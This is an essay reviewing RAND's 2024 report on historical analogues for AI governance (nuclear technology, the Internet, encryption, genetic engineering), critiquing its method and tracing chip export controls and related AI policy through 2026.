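# RAND's 2024 report "Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance"

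## What the report asked, how it compared technologies, and how it was received

RAND, a nonprofit American policy research organization, published the short report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) on 19 August 2024. It opens with the question "What is artificial intelligence (AI) like?" Vermeer compares generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, with four earlier technologies, or analogues: nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. The aim is to learn which parts of their governance might carry over to AI. Governance here means the laws, treaties, standards, guidelines and shared habits that steer how people develop and use a technology.

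### The proposals of 2023

Influential people had already given different answers to the question. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two colleagues wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected that projects to build AI far more capable than any then in existence would eventually need "something like an IAEA", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The AI agency would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Altman repeated the comparison in Abu Dhabi two weeks later. He said AI was "not that dangerous today" but could become dangerous quickly, according to an Associated Press story that Euronews ran as *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency*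 (2023).

In the OpenAI proposal, Altman and his co-authors also wanted to let companies and open-source projects build models below the threshold without licenses or audits, because they thought the risks of 2023's systems were comparable to those of other Internet technologies. They were therefore using two analogues, one for each class of AI. Vermeer's conclusion is similar, but he cites only the press report of the Abu Dhabi speech.

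Others had looked to genetics for precedents. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. A footnote listed human cloning and human germline modification (changes to DNA that a person's descendants inherit) among the technologies on which society had already "hit pause". Nine days after the letter, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added another precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA worked out rules for resuming them.

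A third camp wanted openness. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Vermeer dates to 31 October 2023, concedes that people can abuse openly available models, but argues that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Vermeer reads the statement as a case for governing AI like the Internet, though he notes that it never mentions the Internet.

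Vermeer is a physical scientist with a doctorate in inorganic chemistry who works on the security risks of emerging technologies. His report began as a presentation. Gifts from RAND supporters paid for the written version, two RAND colleagues peer-reviewed it, and it became the first publication in a RAND series called "What Is AI Like?". Vermeer limits the comparison to generative AI. He also warns that AI, like each of the four analogues, is a group of devices, systems and technical knowledge, so different kinds of AI may have different analogues.

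### How the comparison works

Vermeer says he chose these four technologies because influential actors were already proposing to borrow from their governance models, so it was worth checking how far each one resembles AI. He also chose them because they differ in important ways, which widens the range of possible lessons.

He then gives a short history of each technology, with a timeline and a summary of outcomes. The histories cover only events after the start of the Second World War. He chooses episodes that illustrate a lesson, including some in which governance failed, and does not aim to be exhaustive. He defines a governance failure as an outcome that people broadly consider adverse and that results from a breach of existing controls.

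The most prominent of three themes in the histories is consensus on norms, the shared expectations about how people should develop and use a technology. Vermeer argues that governance lasts only while the main parties agree on these norms, and in every case he looks for whether agreement formed or broke down.

Vermeer also distinguishes physical from nonphysical assets. Inspectors can count uranium, missiles or specialized chips, and governments can withhold them. Anyone who has a nonphysical asset, such as knowledge, an algorithm or software, can copy it at almost no cost. For AI, the critical nonphysical asset is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work. A developer that offers a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it, and nobody can recall it.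 Vermeer considers nonphysical assets far harder to govern and observes that effective regimes have concentrated on physical ones. He regards secrecy rules and intellectual property law as often necessary but seldom sufficient.

The remaining theme is partnership between the public and private sectors. Vermeer thinks such partnerships are unavoidable for the technologies with the largest effects, and that governance works better when its designers plan for them.

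With the histories in place, he lists how each technology resembles AI and how it differs. In condensed form the lists read as follows.

| Technology | Similarities to AI | Differences from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear technology | Dual use, meaning both civilian and military applications; a very high threshold of technology and expertise; a catastrophic or existential risk in the eyes of some | Military uses dominated debate on governance, while commercial uses dominate debate on AI; the end products are physical or trackable, while AI's are digital |
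| Internet | An information and communication technology with nonphysical end products; mainly nonmilitary development, without public bodies leading governance | No overt risks to human safety or national security at its inception |
| Encryption products | A nonphysical end product that depends on computing hardware; dual use, with legitimate national security concerns | Development began in the public sector; the security risks of its spread are probably smaller |
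| Genetic engineering | Private actors lead but look to national and international bodies for principles; researchers themselves point out the risks; large funding, high expected benefits and international participation | Not dual use; work on physical entities, under strict laws; broad agreement among researchers that the risks are real |

A separate table, which Vermeer titles "Technology Characteristics Most Relevant to Governance Efforts", sets the four technologies against four characteristics.

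| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks to safety or security | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military applications (dual use) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No* |
| High barriers to entry for developers | Yes | Falling with time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

*Vermeer explains in a footnote that this entry describes biotechnology policies at the time of the Asilomar conference, and that any lessons from this analogue need careful qualification because the technology, the threats and people's perception of them have changed since.

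The last step is conditional. Vermeer does not declare which technology AI resembles most. He describes three situations in which AI might find itself and suggests a model for each:

- **Scenario 1:** AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that governments can monitor and control, in which case an international structure like the nuclear one may suit it.
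- **Scenario 2:** AI poses minimal risks, and governments can leave most governance to the private sector, as they did with the Internet.
- **Scenario 3:** AI is dangerous and easy to develop, and something like the governance of genetic engineering may work better than the controls governments once placed on encryption.

The conditional form is the best feature of the report's design. Readers who disagree about how dangerous AI is, or how expensive it will remain, can still use the report because they only need to decide which scenario they think applies.

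### Testing the method

The report uses analogues that people already invoke, which makes it useful to policymakers who often hear those comparisons. This also limits the lessons it can offer, because the sample reflects what was prominent in 2023 and excludes any technology that nobody influential had mentioned, however instructive its history. Vermeer concedes something similar in a footnote, where he notes that the conditions of scenario 1 could also describe automated vehicles and leaves that comparison to future work. If the conditions fit both automated vehicles and nuclear weapons, they are too loose to show which is the better analogue.

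Encryption fits the stated selection rule least well. For each of the other three models, Vermeer names a 2023 proposal that leans toward it, but he names none that recommends governing AI like encryption. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had come close to recommending this. It compared AI with earlier dual-use technologies and found that AI and cryptography both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. From these similarities it inferred that the default controls for AI might resemble those historically applied to cryptography. Matching AI to older technologies by their features was thus already in use six years before Vermeer's report, though he does not cite this example.

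A larger problem is that the table of characteristics has no column for AI, and Vermeer gives no rule for weighing the characteristics against one another. If the column is filled in from his own scenarios, scenario 1 matches nuclear technology in all four rows. Scenario 2 matches the Internet on risk, the row that matters, because only the Internet has a "No" there. In scenario 3, AI carries risks, has low barriers to entry and, on Vermeer's account, is dual use. If ordinary computers are enough to build it, governments also have no physical asset they can effectively control. AI then matches encryption in all four rows and genetic engineering in only two, yet Vermeer recommends genetic engineering as the model.

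This isn't necessarily a mistake. Vermeer thinks encryption policy went badly, so a close match with encryption is a reason for caution, and he turns to genetic engineering because researchers there built consensus around shared norms. But he is then choosing an analogue by which policies he thinks worked, rather than by the technologies' features. That judgment rests on consensus, which has no row in the table.

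Vermeer counts the governance of nuclear technology and the Internet as mostly successful and treats encryption as a cautionary tale. Encryption is the only one of the four cases with no controllable physical assets, which fits his view that nonphysical assets are hard to govern. But agreement between government, industry and academia also broke down over encryption, which fits his view that norms are essential, and officials failed to keep the private sector engaged, which fits his view of partnership. Any of the three could explain the outcome, and the four histories alone cannot show which did, because there are too few cases to hold two factors constant and vary the third.

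Genetic engineering is the closest to a controlled comparison because it includes both a success and a failure. In the 1970s, researchers observed a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA work. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited, against China's rules. Both cases involved physical materials that could be regulated, so the loss of consensus looks like the better explanation for the failure. It is only a possible one, though, because Vermeer points out that by 2018 the community was also larger, commercial interests were stronger, and the questions were ethical as well as technical.

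Vermeer's definition of governance failure causes a different problem. The embryo editing fits it because the scientist breached existing controls, but much of the damage in the encryption case happened because companies complied with them. The United States used export controls, which require a government license before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. As a result, American software firms probably lost sales, and some products shipped with deliberately weak encryption. Vermeer still calls the episode a governance failure, so "failure" in the report is best read as covering harmful policies as well as breached ones, though he doesn't provide a matching definition of success.

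Another objection is that a table of features leaves out politics. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, a commentary on the nuclear analogy from a research center at RWTH Aachen, argues that the nonproliferation regime came to consist of the instruments states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones available, and warns against "ahistorical juxtapositions". If that is right, any regime depends partly on the politics of its period, which no list of a technology's properties will include. Vermeer's histories cover some of those politics, but the table omits most of them, apart from the footnote on genetic engineering and the entry recording that barriers to the Internet fell over time.

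Vermeer acknowledges much of this. He says that his characteristics are not an exhaustive list of what will shape AI governance, and that he chose them because one or more of the four cases share them. He also says that the global environment has changed substantially since the older regimes emerged, and that the effect on whether their methods would work again is unknown. His answer to the opening question is that AI is "like all these examples, and none of them". He quotes Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, as saying that half of history's lessons are wrong and nobody knows which half. The remark comes from a 2018 chapter by Maas, and Vermeer's list of similarities and differences between AI and nuclear technology draws largely on the same chapter.

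### Reception

The day after publication, the report was the lead item in RAND's Policy Currents newsletter of 20 August 2024, *AI Governance* (2024). The newsletter repeated the line about all and none of the examples and Vermeer's advice to apply what lessons one can and be prepared to adapt. A brief search of the web, news and preprints found no review or sustained critique of the report. This is little evidence of how many officials read it, but it means that most of the criticism relevant to Vermeer's argument comes from people writing about analogies in general.

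The most useful scholarly work that cites Vermeer's report is Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web, and kept only works that engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks. Hatz doesn't list the 43 works, so it is unclear whether Vermeer's report is one of them. It probably is, because Hatz cites it four times, twice in passages that describe what the reviewed works say about an "IAEA for AI" and about the differences between nuclear technology and AI. But Hatz leaves it out of the examples of structured comparisons across several technologies, where it would seem to belong. Hatz also places Vermeer alongside proponents of the IAEA model, which is fair only with the caveat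 that he recommends such a body for scenario 1 alone, and only if all parties agree on the need to reduce certain risks.

Hatz's main argument is that nuclear weapons can be a useful analogy for AI despite the differences between them, because scholars use the analogy for purposes that do not depend on close resemblance. This answers a familiar complaint that the two are too different for the comparison to help. The complaint is still current. Gibbons argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026) that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. One use of the analogy is to borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, for example, reworked mutual assured destruction into a theory in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any one state from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Nuclear history also provides warnings, such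 as the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. And it widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, since statesmen once seriously considered giving up national control of the bomb. Differences between the technologies can themselves provide warnings, because it is useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

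RAND staff had tried using history imaginatively in June 2024, two months before Vermeer's report came out. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes a one-day workshop at which 12 participants imagined a good future with AI in 2045 and worked backward to the steps that might lead there. Case studies of 19th- and early 20th-century technologies and monopolies were meant to keep their speculation realistic and remind them how different the present is from the past, without requiring them to decide whether AI resembles electricity. There is little evidence that the history helped, and the organizers recommend designing future workshops to measure what it adds.

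Hatz's argument supports some uses of Vermeer's method and casts doubt on others. Vermeer's warnings about encryption, and his general points about norms, physical assets and partnership, can be useful even if AI is unlike all four technologies, because they mainly identify what policymakers should watch for. His pairings of scenarios with governance models are easier to challenge, because they suggest borrowing the broad shape of an existing regime, and Hatz grants that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity. Hatz also repeats two cautions from the literature, that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that a lesson from a single case rests on a sample of one. Each pairing therefore needs evidence beyond the table, from the details of how the regime worked and from what has happened to AI since 2024.

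## Nuclear technology and the Internet: the two cases the report counts as mostly successful

### From American monopoly to nonproliferation

Vermeer starts his nuclear history with the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. After 1945 some policymakers in Washington believed the monopoly would last, at least for the foreseeable future. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new federal commission ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. It also prohibited exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Vermeer remarks that the hope of keeping the monopoly lingered for years after it stopped being plausible, and that a monopoly on frontier AI might prove just as unrealistic.

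In the 1960s, President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The weapons did not spread that far, and Vermeer gives much of the credit to a set of overlapping measures. The IAEA, founded in 1957, grew out of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace initiative, which aimed to spread nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful use. The agency both promotes nuclear energy and inspects facilities to verify that states are not using it to make weapons (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

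Vermeer calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) arguably the cornerstone of nuclear governance. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* sets out the bargain behind it. States that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology and promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The others agreed to accept IAEA safeguards and not to acquire weapons. The treaty protected peaceful uses of nuclear technology. States also signed test bans in 1963 and 1996, though the second has never come into force. Suppliers of nuclear materials began coordinating their exports in 1974, and a 1987 regime restricted trade in missiles.

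Vermeer counts ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, out of dozens that could have, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and civilian nuclear power has spread. He weighs these successes against the continuing modernization of arsenals, Russia's threats during its war in Ukraine, North Korea's nuclear program, and the likelihood that Atoms for Peace itself sped up proliferation.

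The fact that only ten countries have built nuclear weapons is better evidence that governance worked than the absence of nuclear war is. Fear of retaliation could explain much of that absence, and Vermeer does not try to separate its effect from the effect of governance.

The report attributes the successes of nuclear governance to agreement on the danger and control of physical things. Governments could picture in detail the use of hundreds or thousands of warheads, followed by a nuclear winter. Hiroshima, Nagasaki, later weapons tests and the Chernobyl accident entrenched public fear. Secrecy helped less, because nobody could recover a nuclear secret once it leaked and a determined state could repeat the research anyway. Nonproliferation therefore came to focus on materials, tests and delivery systems.

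AI resembles nuclear technology in its dual uses and possible dangers, but its end products are digital. Vermeer writes that scenarios of AI catastrophe in 2024 were less detailed and rigorous than those of nuclear catastrophe, and that the public may never fear AI in the same way. He concedes that the nuclear model will be of limited use if governments find no physical asset comparable to fissionable material.

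### Why one plan failed and the treaty succeeded

Vermeer does not discuss the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the new United Nations in 1946. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan combined safeguards, verification and international oversight. Under this and related proposals of the period, nations would have handed over nuclear technology to an international body with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities.

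The Soviet Union had clear reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan. According to a 2026 forum post, *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the proposal would have bypassed the Soviet veto in the Security Council, opened Soviet territory to intrusive inspection and ended the country's bomb project in return for an American promise to disarm later. Talks dragged on until the Soviet test of 1949.

A later RAND study, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), by Benjamin Boudreaux, Edward Geist and two colleagues, compares the failed Baruch Plan with the NPT. (Vermeer thanks Boudreaux and Geist for discussions that helped him draft his own report.) According to Hatz's account of the study, Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and found that both gained by keeping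 other states from getting nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and his colleagues expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from collective restraint.

Vermeer's emphasis on consensus needs substantial correction. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments knew what an atomic bomb did to a city but still could not agree. Elisabeth Röhrlich, the historian who wrote the RWTH Aachen commentary, likewise finds it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop proliferation. Some people who built the early nuclear order thought the weapons would spread whatever they did, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create. So the lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima matters less than Vermeer suggests. Such a disaster would not by itself produce a treaty,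 because rivals would still need terms that neither regarded as a trap.

### Scenario 1 and the AI of 2026

In Scenario 1, AI is dangerous, dual use, costly and physically controllable. Vermeer thinks elements of nuclear governance may suit this scenario, including an "IAEA for AI" if all parties agree on the need to reduce certain risks. He wants such a body to assure other countries that they can benefit from AI without building their own research infrastructure, which is close to what Atoms for Peace offered.

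The condition about resources clearly holds for the most advanced systems. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that five large technology companies together made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, and that the International Energy Agency expected the figure to rise by 75 percent in 2026, to at least $700 billion. It also reports that only a few companies can make the chips.

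Those chips are the obvious counterpart to fissionable material. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a full regime based on them. Countries would regulate frontier AI at home according to the computing power it uses, and an International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor those rules. A Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the NPT would support the agency and extend existing export controls. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, favor controlling chips because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. They also point out two weaknesses in the comparison. Chips emit no radiation, which makes them harder for inspectors to detect, and nuclear technology has no equivalent of the release of trained model weights, which can undo controls on hardware.

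The quantities involved also make chips easier to control than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, so nuclear inspectors have to account for almost all of it. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so a control regime could miss a fair number of them and still constrain a rival.

Despite American controls, over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws one to two kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips.

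The policy has also changed direction repeatedly. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licenses to send certain advanced chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that let officials consider such sales case by case, as ABC News reports. It is hard to reconcile treating chips as a counterpart to plutonium with letting the United States take a share of sales to its main rival.

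The United States then tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best chips had been renting time on them in other countries, a gap described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. An interim final rule on overseas access to advanced computing took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export and gives providers until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license or cut off access. By early December, SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers had delayed or canceled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may respond by training models at home and running them abroad.

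The remote-access rule has no close nuclear parallel because plutonium, unlike a chip, can't be used remotely. The rule is too recent to judge. Enforcement is also in question, as members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore. The administration is divided over chip sales, and it announced the tighter restrictions in the same week that Trump was due to visit China, as Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports.

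Chips are partly controllable for now, and controls on them can slow a competitor and raise its costs. But these controls have little in common with the NPT, in which two rivals cooperated to restrain third parties. One country is using them to restrain its chief rival, which is much closer to the nuclear policy of 1946.

Governments also don't agree on the danger, although more of them now talk about it. In September 2026 the heads of major AI companies appealed to the United Nations for regulation, according to an Associated Press account quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). World leaders there called for reining in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation needed practical solutions.

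People continue to propose new institutions. A week before the UN meetings, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must do so again. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy is more doubtful. He told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that an AI counterpart of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

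Scenario 1 therefore fits frontier AI fairly well on cost and dual use, but only partly on physical control. Vermeer also says that an agency requires all parties to agree, and they still have not.

### Is nonproliferation the wrong frame?

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison at its root. They give three reasons:

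- AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, whereas the most important geopolitical application of splitting the atom is a weapon.
- AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that its owners can keep from others. A few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate the chip supply chain, but smugglers already get around the controls, Chinese firms may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best chips.
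- A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position. The value of AI rises gradually with performance.

They describe the nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only while its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They think export controls on AI gain time, and that the policy question is how to use it. That time is less useful if openly available models less capable than the leading ones are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armed forces.

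Much of this is compatible with Vermeer's view. He recommends the nuclear model only where governments can control a physical asset, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments cannot do so with AI. Horowitz and Kahn also hold AI governance to a standard that nuclear governance never met. Nonproliferation slowed the spread of nuclear weapons enough that ten states acquired them, where Kennedy had feared as many as 25 would. By that measure, slowing the spread of AI would count as success.

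Horowitz and Kahn's point that AI's value comes in degrees is harder to answer. The NPT could draw its line at a nuclear test, which a state has either carried out or not. An AI treaty would need a threshold of computing power or capability, and would have to keep changing it as algorithms improved. They accept that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting lead, which would make AI's value all-or-nothing as well, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

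A related objection is that inspectors can tell civilian nuclear facilities from military ones, while a bank and an army may use the same AI model. Röhrlich replies that the nuclear distinction was never so clear. She writes that most proliferation crises were disputes over where peaceful use ended, and that the thresholds were set through political, legal and technical negotiation. The dispute over Iran's uranium enrichment is a familiar example.

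Negotiators could in principle draw a line for AI too, but it would be harder than it was for nuclear technology, which had visible infrastructure in a narrow niche. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that Horowitz co-edited, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often identical, so verification would require access to a state's military and economic secrets.

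Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose creating the missing distinction between military and civilian AI. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that sets standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military systems recognizable. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to lucrative markets. The cartel would not need a monopoly on any input, so it avoids Horowitz and Kahn's main objection. But it would need the United States and China to want their military AI to be recognizable, and neither has an obvious reason to want that yet.

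Horowitz and Kahn prefer existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the United Nations agencies for civil aviation and telecommunications. This approach suits the many ordinary uses of AI, but it does less to address dangers that arise before anyone sells a product, for instance while a model is being trained.

### How the Internet came to govern itself

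The Internet connects separately designed networks through a shared set of rules, called TCP/IP, that lets them exchange data. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, RAND and Britain's National Physical Laboratory independently developed the underlying ideas between 1961 and 1967, and the details of TCP/IP were published in 1974. Vermeer thinks what followed may be the best example of a public-private partnership led by the private sector.

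The US government funded the Internet's early development. The Pentagon's research agency paid for the first contracts, and federal money supported testbeds and early versions through the 1970s. The government was also a key early customer for systems that would otherwise have been risky investments. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation ran NSFNET, the backbone that connected regional research networks. It told those networks to find commercial customers to lower costs, and shaped its policies to encourage private long-distance networks. In 1995 it stopped funding NSFNET, and the private sector took over the infrastructure.

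Engineers wrote the Internet's rules by circulating ideas in open, informal documents called Requests for Comment, and others criticized the ideas and tried them out. Vermeer contrasts this with the closed, formal procedures of older bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. Horowitz and Kahn recommend that body as one of the models for AI. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for the Internet, still uses Requests for Comment.

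This independence limited governments' control over the Internet. The US government had funded the network, but the IETF once refused its request to modify protocols so that authorities could lawfully gain access to communications. The IETF replied that the change would harm security and privacy, stifle innovation and burden developers. Governments regained some control through the physical equipment that carries the traffic.

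Vermeer uses the Internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, which comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change its design but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, changing it has become difficult and expensive.

His example is the Domain Name System, which translates a website's name into the numerical address computers use. The original design neither encrypted these requests nor let a computer check that an answer was genuine. A government that controls a network can therefore see which site someone is looking for and return a false address. Vermeer suggests that a different design might have made such censorship harder. Engineers have since added protections, but they had to fit them to a system already in use worldwide. Vermeer declines to say whether more government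 control from the start would have been better, but he says people with other perspectives might have foreseen other risks.

### Scenario 2 and the "No" in the Internet column

In scenario 2, where AI poses minimal risks, governments could leave most rules to private communities that work by consensus. Governments would still fund promising research that investors neglect, keep it going through downturns, and protect the public from harms such as privacy violations and biased decisions.

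The scenario depends on a single entry in Vermeer's comparison, the "No" for security and safety risks under the Internet. That entry describes the Internet's early years, and Vermeer himself notes that concerns about critical infrastructure, for example, came much later. He limits the dual-use entry for genetic engineering to the time of the Asilomar conference but sets no such limit on the Internet's "No", which would have to be "Yes" for the Internet of the 2020s.

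The Internet model has therefore been tried on a technology whose dangers nobody had foreseen when its governance took shape. AI is different because, as Vermeer says, people have associated it with risks to safety and security from the beginning. The Collingridge dilemma makes the problem worse, since a government has to judge that risks are minimal when it knows least about them. If it hands over the rules and turns out to be wrong, it may end up in the same position as Washington did with the IETF.

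Vermeer intends his scenarios to apply to different kinds of AI, and Scenario 2 is still reasonable for particular uses. A tool that transcribes meetings, for example, does not need an inspectorate. But a government that delegates would be wise to keep some power to intervene, and it begins with less influence than the National Science Foundation had. The foundation could set terms for the early networks because it was paying for them, whereas private companies are paying for the AI boom. These companies are also competitors, and they probably do not form a community that could govern itself by consensus. Several of their leaders have asked the United Nations for regulation instead.

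Vermeer argues that people who want AI governance built on openness, such as the signatories of Mozilla's statement, need to explain how openness would address the serious risks that worry others. Otherwise, agreement will be out of reach in some areas. They also need to explain how to deal with rivals who do not share the Internet's norms, because he thinks an international race might be the greatest source of risk.

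The advocates can fairly say that open scrutiny has made the Internet's software safer. Scrutiny helped because operators could repair flaws once somebody found them. The developer of an open-weight model can also release a corrected version, but anyone who wants the dangerous one can keep using their copy.

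## Encryption: the case the report treats as a warning

### How the controls rose and fell

Before the 1970s hardly anyone outside the US government had a use for encryption. Then the Defense Department began to worry about Soviet spying on communications inside the United States, businesses started sending valuable information over computer networks, and academics with grants from the National Science Foundation invented public key cryptography. In this method, each user has two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key can unlock it, so strangers can communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence by intercepting foreign communications, feared that people abroad would adopt the method and send messages it could not read.

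The NSA tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. It then warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, that a symposium on cryptography would violate arms export rules. The press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

In 1979 the NSA discussed the problem in public for the first time. With the National Science Foundation and the American Council on Education, it held talks with academics, who accepted that the government had a legitimate need to review some research. The two sides also agreed on limits to the review. Vermeer credits these talks with the early success of encryption policy.

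For the next two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions. Officials refused to approve exports of products whose encryption was too strong or that did not provide for key escrow, the practice of keeping a spare decryption key for authorized requests. Meanwhile banks, online shops and hospitals came to depend on encryption. Companies felt that officials had shut them out of the decisions, and the consensus of 1979 largely disappeared.

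In 1996 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. The council concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm and that US policy did not meet society's needs. New legislation and free-speech lawsuits then weakened the controls, and the government dismantled most of them within a few years.

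The best known of the lawsuits concerned Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment protected Snuffle's source code because the code was expressive as well as functional. According to a legal analysis in Lawfare, the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the State Department settled before the judges could rule and allowed Bernstein to post his work. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, but other courts have cited it widely. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

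### Four costs and two lessons

Vermeer counts four costs of the policy:

- Determined users got strong encryption anyway, including some of those who worried the security services most.
- US software companies appear to have lost market share to foreign competitors that faced no such restrictions.
- The government, and the NSA in particular, lost the trust of industry and the public.
- Security suffered. The controls slowed the adoption of encryption inside the United States, and engineers wrote weak "export-grade" ciphers into technical standards, where they outlasted the rules. These ciphers left flaws that came to light as late as 2015 and, in a radio standard used by police and other public safety organizations, 2023.

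Vermeer partly qualifies the first drawback, since he thinks the controls very likely did limit the spread of strong encryption around the world. If slowing the spread of nuclear weapons counts as a success, slowing the spread of encryption should count for something too. The benefit is hard to measure because intelligence agencies do not publish what they were able to read in the meantime. The evidence for the drawbacks is public, so any outside assessment will probably lean against the controls. Still, the secret benefit would have to be large to justify a policy that weakened the country's own security for decades.

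Vermeer draws two lessons for AI. The first is that policymakers should be wary of any control that depends substantially on stopping the distribution of nonphysical assets, such as software or model weights. The government failed to contain open-source encryption such as OpenPGP, and he thinks it might have similar trouble with open-source AI models. The second lesson, to which he gives more weight, is that governments should avoid policies that set national security against economic security. He considers the country's economic strength part of its security.

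### Eighteen days in June 2026

Less than two years after Vermeer's report came out, the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, requiring a license before any foreign person could access the company's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

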